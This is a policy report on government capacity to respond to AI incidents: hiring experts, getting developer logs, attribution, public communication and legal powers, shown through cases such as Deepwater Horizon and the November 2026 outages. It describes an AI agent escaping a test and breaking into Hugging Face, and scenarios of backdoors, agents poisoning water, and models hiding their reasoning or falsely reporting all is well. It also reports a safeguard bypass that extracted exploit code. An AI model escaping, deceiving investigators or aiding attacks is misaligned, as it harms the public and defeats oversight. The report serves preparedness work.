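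The National Security Agency (NSA) may have more people who understand AI-driven hacking, but their number is secret. Under the June executive order, the NSA's director sets the classified standard for dangerous cyber abilities and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. The Energy Department's national laboratories have supercomputers, weapons scientists and staff with security clearances. One interviewee told O'Brien and colleagues that the laboratories had more AI expertise than people realised, although they too struggled to recruit.

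Britain's institute is better funded but has a weaker claim to see the models. It cannot compel a company to share one, and in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that access resumed after 17 days. If a model released in those 17 days had caused an incident in Britain, the institute's staff would have had no earlier work on it to draw on.

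### Bringing in outsiders

O'Brien and colleagues asked AI security specialists which crises could plausibly require outside help within two to five years, and chose seven.

| Crisis | What the outside experts would do |
|---|---|
| A company's model works out secrets about US spy satellites from public information | Find out what it revealed and to whom |
| A military warning system sends alerts without the required human checks | Establish whether the cause is bad data, tampering or the model itself |
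| A foreign state activates a backdoor in an AI system that protects infrastructure | Find the trigger while keeping essential services running |
| An AI agent built for espionage escapes during a test | Work out how to recognise its copies |
| Hackers steal and publish the weights of a model skilled in biological design | Judge what the model enables people to do |
| Attackers trick a model into helping them create a new pathogen | Trace which models and design tools they used |
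| An AI agent at a drug company designs a poison and tries to get it into a reservoir | Shut the agent down and check others like it |

These are informed guesses, and O'Brien and colleagues do not rank them by likelihood. But eight months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, which makes the fourth look less far-fetched.

The government could not hire technical experts fast enough to respond to a severe AI incident. Even its quicker hiring routes usually take three to six months. A Secret clearance takes several months more, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take six months to over a year. Only US citizens can get these clearances, and most people in the United States with doctorate-level AI training were born abroad.

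Each of the three most promising hiring routes has a legal or financial obstacle. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff and share the cost of their salaries, but agencies can't borrow from for-profit companies, which rules out the frontier developers. Agencies can appoint a company's engineers as temporary experts or consultants, but those appointees may not do the work of regular employees. Appointments under Schedule A, a set of exceptions to normal hiring rules, allow a wider range of work but provide no way to share salary costs, and top researchers at AI companies can earn millions of dollars a year, far above the federal pay ceiling.

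O'Brien and colleagues therefore want the government to do the slow work beforehand. Their main proposal is a national AI reserve corps of experts who already have clearances, train together, and keep their regular jobs until the government calls them up. Reservists would serve as special government employees, a legal category for people who work for the government at most 130 days a year. The government could also sign "zero-hour" contracts that keep specialists on standby. Other proposals include a new hiring route for AI emergencies, faster clearances, recruiters who understand the field, and an inventory of the experts each agency already has.

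There is no public sign that the government has created the reserve corps or the new hiring route. The Tech Force, which the federal personnel office announced in December 2025, recruits technologists for two-year terms, mostly to modernise government systems. It could increase the number of technologists inside government, but it is not an emergency reserve.

Standby contracts are probably the quickest option, because the government already funds research centres, such as MITRE and RAND, whose contracts it could extend. It could also reduce the clearance problem by dividing the work. A developer's logs are commercial records, so an engineer without a clearance could study them while cleared staff compared the findings with classified intelligence.

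### When the company holds the evidence

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and left oil pouring from a well 1,500 metres below the surface of the Gulf of Mexico. BP controlled the cameras at the leak. The official estimate of the flow rose repeatedly as the government got better data.

| Date in 2010 | Official estimate, barrels a day | Main basis |
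|---|---|---|
| 24 April | 1,000 | Early reports from BP and the Coast Guard |
| 28 April | 5,000 | A government scientist's judgement from the oil on the surface |
| 27 May | 12,000 to 19,000 | Video, aerial images and other data |
| 15 June | 35,000 to 60,000 | Better video, sonar and pressure readings |
| 2 August | 62,000 at first, falling to 53,000 | Pressure readings taken as BP closed the well |

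The estimate of 5,000 barrels a day stood for four weeks and was about a twelfth of the final estimate. BP released a short video of the leak on 12 May, under pressure from Congress. Within about a day, an engineer at Purdue University had used it to estimate a flow of roughly 70,000 barrels a day, which was much closer to the final estimate.

The low figure mattered in late May, when BP tried to plug the well by pumping in heavy mud. According to the Justice Department, BP's engineers had already concluded that this was unlikely to work if the flow exceeded 15,000 barrels a day. The attempt failed. In 2012 BP pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress, admitting that it had withheld documents and given false information about the flow. Staff of the presidential commission on the spill concluded that the low estimates had made the government look either incompetent or less than candid.

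Independent experts did much better once they had the readings. When BP closed a new cap on 15 July, the pressure settled at about 6,600 pounds per square inch. Engineers had expected more than 7,500 if the well was intact and less than 6,000 if oil was escaping underground, so the result was ambiguous. Some government scientists wanted to reopen the cap. Paul Hsieh, a government hydrologist in California, received a phone photograph of the pressure data and built a model overnight showing that the well could be intact. The cap stayed closed, and the leak ended.

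An AI developer's logs would be equivalent to BP's video and pressure readings. Governments should agree on access to them before an incident, including who may copy the raw records, which engineers will explain them, and how quickly investigators can get the exact version of the model that was running. Agreements to test models before release may not cover any of this. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the description of CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website, so outsiders cannot easily check whether those agreements do.

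Investigators also need evidence that the developer does not control, such as cloud companies' billing and network records and victims' logs. If the developer reports that its agent reached three companies and a cloud provider's records show connections to nine, officials will know within hours that the developer's figure is too low.

### When officials stop believing the company

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Prime Minister Naoto Kan could not get clear answers from the plant's operator, TEPCO, or from the regulator. On the morning of 12 March he flew to the plant to question the manager. The chair of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission assured Kan that there would be no hydrogen explosion, but one destroyed the top of a reactor building that afternoon. The prime minister's office increasingly dealt with the plant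 directly.

By the early hours of 15 March, Kan believed that TEPCO meant to abandon the plant. He went to the company's headquarters to forbid it and set up a joint government and company office there. TEPCO moved about 650 workers to a neighbouring plant that day and kept about 70 on site.

The Japanese parliament's investigating commission reported in 2012 that it found no evidence that TEPCO had planned a complete withdrawal. It attributed the misunderstanding partly to vague messages from TEPCO's president. It also concluded that the prime minister's office had disrupted the chain of command and taken up the time of people trying to control the reactors. But Kan had good reasons for distrust. The commission called the accident man-made and found that the regulators had become captive to the industry they oversaw, partly because TEPCO knew so much more than they did. A separate private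 inquiry thought the joint office had improved the flow of information.

If that office had opened on the first day, with government engineers who already knew the plant, Kan would have had less reason to intervene personally. Officials in the European AI exercises similarly depended on the developer. A government could prepare by sending a few technical staff to each large developer for regular drills, so that they know its systems and can join its response team within an hour. They should report what they see to the lead agency but leave the company's engineers to operate the systems.

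### Experts with something to lose

An engineer who owns shares in the developer could lose a lot of money if investigators blame its model, and a rival's engineer might gain. Early evidence is usually open to more than one interpretation, so these interests can affect the advice even if neither engineer lies.

US conflict-of-interest rules address this, but O'Brien and colleagues found that they also keep useful people out. Few engineers would sell their shares for a few weeks of government work, especially if the rules might restrict what they could do afterwards. Barring everyone with industry links would not work, because it would exclude experts such as Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, who used to work at OpenAI. Collin Burns, who came from Anthropic, lost his job as CAISI's director in April after four days, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's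 dislike of that company. His removal deprived CAISI of an expert without making it more independent.

Britain has similar disputes. In September 2026, the chair of the House of Commons science committee objected to Matt Clifford's plan to keep chairing a public research funding agency while taking a senior role at Anthropic, calling it "a clear conflict of interest" in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Public bodies can also depend on a company's support. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). A laboratory that relied on the two companies for computing power might find it awkward to investigate them.

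The developer's engineers should explain the model and carry out the shutdown, since nobody else can do it as fast, but people with no stake in the company should decide whether the shutdown worked and what caused the incident. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres independently assess new models, because their contracts restrict outside work and they take no money from developers. The same centres could check a developer's conclusions in an emergency, although O'Brien and colleagues doubt that they have enough AI specialists to manage alone.

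Political pressure can distort findings too. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The move could get their advice to the president sooner, but critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute findings the industry disliked. A written record of the experts' original advice, available to investigators afterwards, would offer some protection without slowing anyone down.

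### Experts who disagree

Britain's main scientific advisers during COVID-19, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), gave ministers a single consensus view. On 16 March 2020, SAGE thought cases might be doubling every five to six days. A week later, it estimated that the number of patients in intensive care was doubling every three to four days. Over two weeks, an epidemic grows about sixfold at the first rate and about 16-fold at the second.

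The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report found that ministers had heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion before the pandemic and had not challenged it enough. It also found that groupthink had often undermined the advice. The second report, in November 2025, praised the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) for producing high-quality advice at great speed but said the government had not given it clear objectives. It recommended recruiting SAGE's experts more openly. The inquiry directed much of its criticism at the political leaders who made the decisions. It cited modelling in which a lockdown a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, or 48 per cent of the total, though that figure depends on the model's assumptions.

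AI specialists disagree more than epidemiologists do, and they have far fewer past incidents to learn from. A consensus statement would hide this from ministers. Advisers could instead write down their estimates individually before discussing them, then give ministers the full range, the reasons the estimates differ, and the observation most likely to resolve the disagreement.

Disagreement among experts may not affect the decision. Suppose officials have decided to isolate a data centre if there is more than a 5 per cent chance that an agent has copied itself there. If three experts put the chance at 10, 30 and 60 per cent, all three estimates support isolation. If they put it at 1, 4 and 20 per cent, the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, and the next hour is best spent on whatever check would narrow the range.

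### Questions nobody can answer yet

More experts would not help with some questions. Investigators can establish which commands an agent ran, but they may be unable to say why it ran them or whether it would run them again. In O'Brien and colleagues' military scenario, the model hides its reasoning when investigators question it. The UK AI Security Institute said in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

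When a minister presses for answers, it would be more useful for an adviser to separate what is known from the logs, what experts infer from them and what nobody knows than to guess. The adviser should also say when the next update will come. Officials can keep a model offline without knowing why it acted as it did, and preserve an exact copy for researchers to study later. The model's developer will want a date for switching it back on. Officials should set testable conditions, such as a week of restricted operation without another escape attempt, rather than wait for an explanation that may take years.

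### Could AI systems do the analysis?

AI systems could ease the shortage of experts by reading logs, comparing incidents and testing software overnight. They would be especially useful when an agent has taken tens of thousands of actions. But the system doing the analysis might have the same fault that caused the incident, or an attacker might have tampered with it.

O'Brien and colleagues describe this problem in their infrastructure scenario, in which grid operators use an AI system to watch for intruders. Power flows begin to fluctuate, but the system keeps reporting that all is well. The operators become suspicious because the system has stopped flagging a kind of probe it used to detect regularly. They can notice this only because they have its past results and separate measurements of the power flow.

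A second AI system helps investigators only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose an intruder takes 200 actions and each system misses 20 of them. If their errors are independent, both will miss only about two of the same actions. If they are copies of the same model, they may miss the same 20. Investigators should therefore use a model from a different developer, on machines that the suspect system cannot reach. Even then the errors may overlap, because developers train their models on much of the same text and use similar methods.

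Investigators can partly measure how well the system detects hostile activity by adding 50 known examples to a copy of the logs and counting how many it finds. They should also require it to cite the log entry behind each claim so that a person can check it. Citations work well for catching false alarms, but they help much less when the system reports that no copies of an agent remain, because there is no entry to check. The test may not help either, because a new kind of agent may not resemble any of the 50 examples.

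## What can officials say and do before the cause is known?

Well before anyone knows the cause, officials can tell people what has stopped working, what to do about it and when to expect more news. A run of technology failures in the United States in November 2026 tested how well the federal government could do this. Officials found no sign that hackers or AI systems had attacked anything, and nothing had contradicted them by early December. But they gave the public several different accounts of what had gone wrong, and even some of the president's allies wanted better answers.

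### The November outages

The first failure began on the evening of Wednesday 11 November. Microsoft's systems automatically moved traffic from Teams, its chat and video service, onto servers that also handled Outlook email. This triggered a bug that made the servers run out of memory. Other automatic systems then sent the traffic to healthy servers, which failed too. Microsoft took about 15 hours to realise how serious the problem was and another 15 to start rolling out a fix, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026). At the worst point, on 12 November, more than 80 per cent of Outlook's servers had stopped responding.

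On Friday 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide for about four and a half hours, the longest such halt since 11 September 2001. Radar and communications had become unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026) reported that airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights between Friday and Sunday.

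More systems failed the following week. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) lists the failures by date. Many of the officials' remarks appear in The Straits Times' *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’* (2026) and in Matishak's (2026) account of a House hearing, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*.

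| Date | What failed | What federal officials said |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November | Air traffic control | Aviation officials blamed work to replace old copper wire |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's banking services and some United Airlines systems | Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said the events were unrelated, then repeated an unnamed expert's belief that AI was responsible |
| 17 November | An internal NSA network, and some Apple and Marriott services | Trump said "It's fine". Secretary of State Marco Rubio saw "zero evidence" of an attack. Intelligence director Jay Clayton was "fairly confident" that no state was involved. Mullin was 98 per cent certain it was not a cyberattack |
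| 18 November | No new major failure | Clayton ruled out a coordinated or state-sponsored attack "based on what we know today". Mullin repeated his 98 per cent. The FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, saw "no indication whatsoever" of malicious activity |

Republican senator Josh Hawley said that if the failures were unconnected, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world". Rick Scott, another Republican senator, said even he felt he was not getting the whole story. Shoppers began stocking up at Costco, and rumours of a coming blackout spread online, according to Tangermann (2026), *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing*.

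People had some reason to be suspicious. In October, the month before, security researchers had used AI to find so many serious flaws that specialists called the month "Black October". The FBI had just warned about ARTEX, an open-source AI platform that hackers were using to automate attacks. Clients of the insurance firm Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May.

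### What had gone wrong

By early December most of the organisations had given at least a short explanation.

| System | Explanation | Known link to a security fix |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A bug that had been in its data centres since July | None reported |
| Air traffic control | A new router in Arkansas that flooded the network with messages | None reported |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in hardware on the bank's own premises | None reported |
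| United Airlines | An unspecified "technology issue" | None reported |
| Apple | An internal update | None reported |
| NSA | Routine maintenance | Clayton said the agency was fixing a flaw that AI had found in PHP, a programming language |

Clayton said in general terms that AI tools were finding flaws faster, so organisations were installing more fixes and upgrades, and their old and new equipment did not always work together. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the intelligence committee, gave a similar account. The Washington Sun reported that the NSA and Wall Street executives had privately told members of Congress the same thing, though Reuters could not verify this. On 3 December, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* also concluded that efforts to fix flaws found by AI appeared to be the cause.

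This is plausible, but the published details support it directly only for the NSA. Microsoft's trouble started when it rerouted traffic, and the bug was four months old. Ageing equipment better explains the halt to flights. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December that a contractor's technician had tried and failed to install the router in October. According to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), the technician returned on 13 November and forced the installation through, unaware that the fibre-optic line had a fault. This set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line.

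Outside experts were cautious. In ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026), Arun Sundararajan of New York University said that AI had greatly improved flaw detection but had not sped up fixes to the same degree. His colleague Vasant Dhar said that no one had "fully explained anything". Several of the organisations had cut staff, although there is no evidence that this caused the failures.

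The attention may partly explain the apparent pattern. Marriott's sign-in problems, or complaints from a few thousand of Apple's hundreds of millions of users, would seldom make national news in an ordinary week.

### Four questions about the cause

Attribution means establishing who or what caused an incident. It is easier to manage as four separate questions, because investigators can often answer some of them months before the others.

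Officials usually start by asking whether the incident was an accident. Maintenance records show what changed shortly before the failure, and login records may show whether an intruder was present. It makes sense to check recent changes first, but Microsoft's engineers undid their latest updates without any effect. A nationwide halt to flights in January 2023 also raised fears of an attack, and about a week later the FAA found that contractors had accidentally deleted files.

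Investigators also need to find the system where the trouble began. They can compare the times of the first errors on different machines and check which systems could reach each other. In November some people suspected SMART, a new AI tool for managing air traffic. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy denied that it was connected to the core radar and tracking systems, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing*. Investigators could use network records to confirm or refute his claim within hours. If an AI agent was involved, it may have left behind its instructions or a long series of commands entered faster than a person could type.

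If an agent was involved, someone has to establish whose model it used. The developer is usually best placed to identify the model, as OpenAI was after the Hugging Face break-in. If the model is open-weight, investigators may have to find a copy on a seized server. Asking the agent is unreliable, because a model trained on another model's answers sometimes gives that model's name instead of its own.

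The hardest question is often who directed the attack. Payments, reused servers and intercepted messages can help answer it, but attackers can plant false clues. Russian hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics, for example, made their code resemble North Korea's. If AI agents carried out the attack, nobody may have directed it.

Knowing which AI model was used in an attack is not enough to identify the attacker. Curi describes recent attacks on South Korean financial companies in which a hacker from China allegedly used Chinese models to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. The hacker also asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell the data. Someone who knew about only some of these models might have blamed the Chinese government or Anthropic, depending on which ones they knew about.

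Officials should publish each answer separately, with its own level of confidence. If they are 90 per cent sure of each of four answers, and errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is about 66 per cent (0.9⁴).

Past cyberattacks suggest how long the last answer can take.

| Attack | Who governments blamed | Time from attack or discovery to formal public attribution |
|---|---|---|
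| Sony Pictures, 2014 | North Korea | 25 days |
| Viasat satellite internet, 2022 | Russia | Two and a half months |
| SolarWinds, discovered in 2020 | Russia | Four months |
| WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals, 2017 | North Korea | Seven months |
| NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine, 2017 | Russia | Seven and a half months |
| Winter Olympics, 2018 | Russia | 32 months |

Governments often suspect a culprit long before they name one, and they may delay for diplomatic reasons. They can also give a provisional answer first. About three weeks after the SolarWinds hack was discovered, US agencies said it was "likely Russian in origin", and they formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service in April.

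### Acting without the answer

The halt to flights is an example of acting before the cause is known. Controllers could not rely on their radar, so keeping planes on the ground made sense whether a hacker or a router problem was the cause. But retaliation depends on who is responsible, as the disputes among RAND's players showed.

Mullin's 98 per cent still left a one-in-50 chance of an attack, which is enough to justify a precaution if responding late would do more than 49 times as much harm as a false alarm. Asking the banks and airlines to preserve their logs easily passes this test because it would do very little harm if the alarm were false, but disconnecting the banks from the internet probably does not pass.

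### What research on crisis communication supports

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island is a classic argument for having one regular spokesperson. For two days the plant's owner, state officials and the federal regulator contradicted one another. President Carter then sent Harold Denton, a senior official at the regulator, who became the main source of information about the reactor. By then the governor had advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. About 144,000 people left, and most of those surveyed later gave confusing information as one of their reasons. The danger was also receding by the time Denton's briefings began to have an effect, so they don't fully explain the calm that followed.

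Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, published in 2020. Giving a numerical range with a figure reduced trust only slightly, while vague wording reduced it somewhat more. The experiments used facts such as unemployment figures, and frightened people may react differently. Still, officials who claim certainty and turn out to be wrong probably lose more trust than those who give a range.

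Studies of disaster warnings have found that people are more likely to act if a warning tells them who is in danger, what to do and by when. People also look for confirmation before acting, so other officials should repeat the spokesperson's instructions.

Officials need to correct mistakes quickly. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency accidentally sent an alert to residents' phones warning of an incoming ballistic missile. Staff knew within minutes that the alert was false, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, partly because it had not prepared one.

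### How the government did in November

The administration can fairly argue that its main message was right. Rubio, Clayton and Raia all said there was no evidence of an attack, and Raia said the FBI's cyber teams had been involved "from day one". On 18 November the White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) presented Clayton's and Rubio's position together. Clayton also told Congress that the timing should raise questions and that Americans should ask them, according to Chiacu, Alper and Stone (2026), *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*. Officials' statements were also bound to differ somewhat, since Duffy had to answer for the flights and Clayton for the intelligence.

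Nobody became the regular spokesperson on the outages. The national cyber director was an obvious candidate, but Trump replaced him that week, according to PBS News' *Mounting tech disruptions raise concerns about U.S. cybersecurity* (2026). Duffy and Mullin gave varying explanations for the halt to flights, and other officials briefed reporters anonymously. A day after Trump said things were fine, Vice President JD Vance withdrew from a conference to attend meetings about the outages.

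Clayton handled uncertainty best, by tying his conclusion to what officials knew that day. Mullin's figure of 98 per cent was at least clear, but he did not explain where it came from. Giving that figure also did not correct his remark about AI, because an AI system could have caused a failure without a hostile hacker. The unnamed expert may only have meant that AI had found the flaws people were fixing. If so, one sentence the next morning could have cleared it up.

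Most reported statements were about the cause, with little practical advice. Officials could have told the shoppers who were stocking up whether families needed extra cash or food and when the next update would come. Mullin proposed a useful step for the future, a call with companies about warning customers before major upgrades. People who know that their bank is replacing its software that night are less likely to assume an attack when its app stops working.

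### Messages from fake officials

A regular spokesperson is less useful if people can't tell the real one from an imitation. In 2025, someone used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing in messages to three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. In 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread online, and share prices dipped briefly before local firefighters denied that anything had happened.

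No public report seems to show anyone impersonating a federal official during the November outages. But phishers, who send fraudulent messages to steal passwords, exploited the Microsoft failure, according to a headline linked from iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*.

An outage makes this kind of deception easier. When Outlook and Teams stopped working, many organisations fell back on phone calls and paper. An engineer who got a call from "CISA" asking them to disconnect a server would have had trouble checking it by email. Agencies and infrastructure operators should agree on call-back numbers and keep them on paper, so that staff can hang up and ring the agency themselves. The government could also post every official statement on one well-known page, with the time of the next update, to help the public check a suspicious video without judging whether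 the voice sounds right.

### Companies with their own account

Companies will be preparing their own account of the incident. Curi reported in October 2026 that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had privately rehearsed the public and political reaction to an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely trigger is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power or water, and many people in the industry expect a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI said its exercises did not treat the scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

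The disaster planning Curi describes focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to shape the laws that would follow. They also have a stake in how the attribution questions are answered. A developer would look much worse if its own agents had escaped from a test than if a criminal had found an unexpected way to misuse its model. Rehearsing for a disaster is still sensible, and a company that has practised may give officials better information.

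The dispute over the Arkansas router was a small example. Hours before Bedford testified, the contractor, L3Harris, published a statement blaming an incompatibility between two types of router. Bedford put more emphasis on the faulty line and the technician's decision to force the installation through. Both accounts may be partly right. The FAA had its own interest in the matter, because days after the halt to flights the administration had raised its request for money to modernise air traffic control from $30 billion to $50 billion.

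Officials should still want companies to publish technical details quickly. Within about three days of noticing its outage, Microsoft gave its customers a preliminary report that helped show the bug was months old. In an AI incident, the government's spokesperson could pass on such details while saying which came only from the company and which independent investigators had checked.

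## What could a government lawfully order companies to do?

The US government can get records from an AI company fairly quickly, but no federal law clearly lets it order the company to switch off a model or stop a training run. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls instead, and two of Anthropic's models went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks. Lawyers disagree about whether the order was legal.

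Declaring a national emergency lets the president use powers that Congress has already written into more than 100 laws, but it creates no new ones. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president must name the powers the government will use. The declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end it sooner, but needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.

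| Order | Most useful existing power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over information | Warrants, subpoenas and the Defense Production Act | Reading customers' conversations generally takes a warrant |
| Stop serving a model | Export controls | They cover foreign users, and may not cover online access at all |
| Stop a training run | None that clearly applies | Training a dangerous model is not in itself a federal crime |
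| Cut off a cloud customer | Sanctions or a court order | Sanctions work only against foreign customers |
| Disconnect a network | Section 706 of the Communications Act | Closing wired networks requires a war or the threat of one |
| Lend staff or computing power | The Defense Production Act | It cannot force an individual engineer to work |

### Handing over information

Investigators don't need a judge's approval to require a company to preserve an account's records for 90 days, and they can extend this by another 90. To read a customer's conversations with a model, they generally need a warrant, which a judge can sign the same day if there is good evidence of a crime. A company may hand over conversations voluntarily if it believes someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

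The developer's own records, such as logs of an internal test, are harder to get quickly if nobody suspects a crime. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the government demand information from businesses for national defence. President Biden used it in an October 2023 order that made developers report large training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on it. Another order could revive the requirement. But officials must define the purpose of a demand before making it, so they should draft the demand before a crisis. Most of the act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

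### Stopping a model: the events of June 2026

The White House order of 2 June invited developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. It called this framework voluntary and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic gave officials a preview of its next model, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

Anthropic released that model on 9 June in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted cyber defenders could use it. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

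The two sides disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the technique could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

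Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One was a law allowing temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

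For the order to be legal, export law must cover the model, and letting someone use it online must count as an export. The second condition is harder to defend, because users receive only the model's answers, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought Commerce lacked this power. The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but the letter restricted users from every foreign country.

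Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Commerce could support its case by pointing to distillation, in which a foreign laboratory copies some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers. But the essay notes that export rules do not treat showing a foreign national a finished program as an export, even though an expert could work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) found the legal basis plausible, partly because some answers might be controlled information about cyber weapons. He thought a ban on all foreign access would depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards had really failed.

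On 26 June Commerce let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that the company says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A customer with employees in Canada had sued on 23 June, but the court may not decide the legal question because the controls ended a week later.

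The effects went beyond Anthropic. OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration. The government reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

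*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis in Lawfare, also concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. Because the framework is secret, outsiders do not know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. The secrecy would matter in an emergency because a developer that does not know what would trigger an order cannot prepare for one.

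The June order was fast but poorly aimed. American customers lost access although the order did not mention them, and the ban on foreign employees could have kept some of Anthropic's engineers from working on the repair. The same method would not stop an American from running a dangerous agent inside the United States.

### Stopping a training run

Export controls could keep a developer's foreign staff away from a model in training, which might slow the work, but American staff could continue. A judge could order a company to stop training if it was breaking some other law, for example by using stolen data.

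The Defense Production Act lets the government require suppliers to fill its orders first. Officials could therefore try to fill a data centre with government work, leaving no capacity for a company's training run. A judge would probably recognise this as a pretext if the government had no real use for the computers. Officials may do better to ask the company to stop, since OpenAI paused its training twice in 2026 without a public order.

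### Cutting off a cloud customer

If the customer is foreign, the president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. President Obama declared one over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and later presidents have renewed it, so the Treasury could act soon after identifying the customer. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services.

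The act is a poor basis for shutting down an American model. It applies to dealings in which a foreigner has an interest, and an exception protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not let the president impose tariffs. Judges who read it that strictly would probably not apply it to an accident at an American company.

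For an American or unidentified customer, the government would need a court order, and it has obtained such orders quickly before. In 2011 the Justice Department persuaded a judge to let it replace the servers controlling Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers, and send the infected machines a command to stop. Officials could use the same approach against an AI agent if they could identify its servers and show that it was breaking the law. But the cloud company can usually suspend the account under its terms of service, which is faster and needs no order.

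### Disconnecting a network

Section 706 of the Communications Act comes closest to an internet off switch. The government can close radio stations during any national emergency the president proclaims, but it can close or take over wired networks only if the president proclaims a war or a threat of war involving the United States. The power over wired networks might cover a Chinese cyberattack, but it would be hard to apply to agents that had escaped from an American company's test. It is also unclear whether a data centre counts as a "facility or station for wire communication", because Congress wrote those words in the 1940s.

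Some industries have more precise rules. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the Energy Secretary can order power companies to take protective measures, including disconnecting equipment. Each order expires after 15 days unless the president finds that the emergency is continuing. The definition of a grid security emergency covers malicious electronic acts, so lawyers might dispute whether it includes a blackout that an AI agent caused while trying to do something else. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to disconnect their own systems, but it has no similar general power over private companies.

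### Borrowing staff and computing power

The Defense Production Act is much better suited to this. Its definition of national defence includes emergency preparedness and protecting critical infrastructure. The government could therefore require a cloud company to run the government's analysis before other customers' work, and would pay for the service. The act protects the company from lawsuits by customers whose work it delays to comply.

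The power to set priorities excludes contracts of employment. Officials could order a developer to provide technical support, but the developer would choose whom to send, and any engineer could resign. A developer that sent its least useful people might not be breaking the law. The maximum penalty for wilfully disobeying a priority order is a fine of only $10,000 and a year in prison.

### What the 1952 steel case implies

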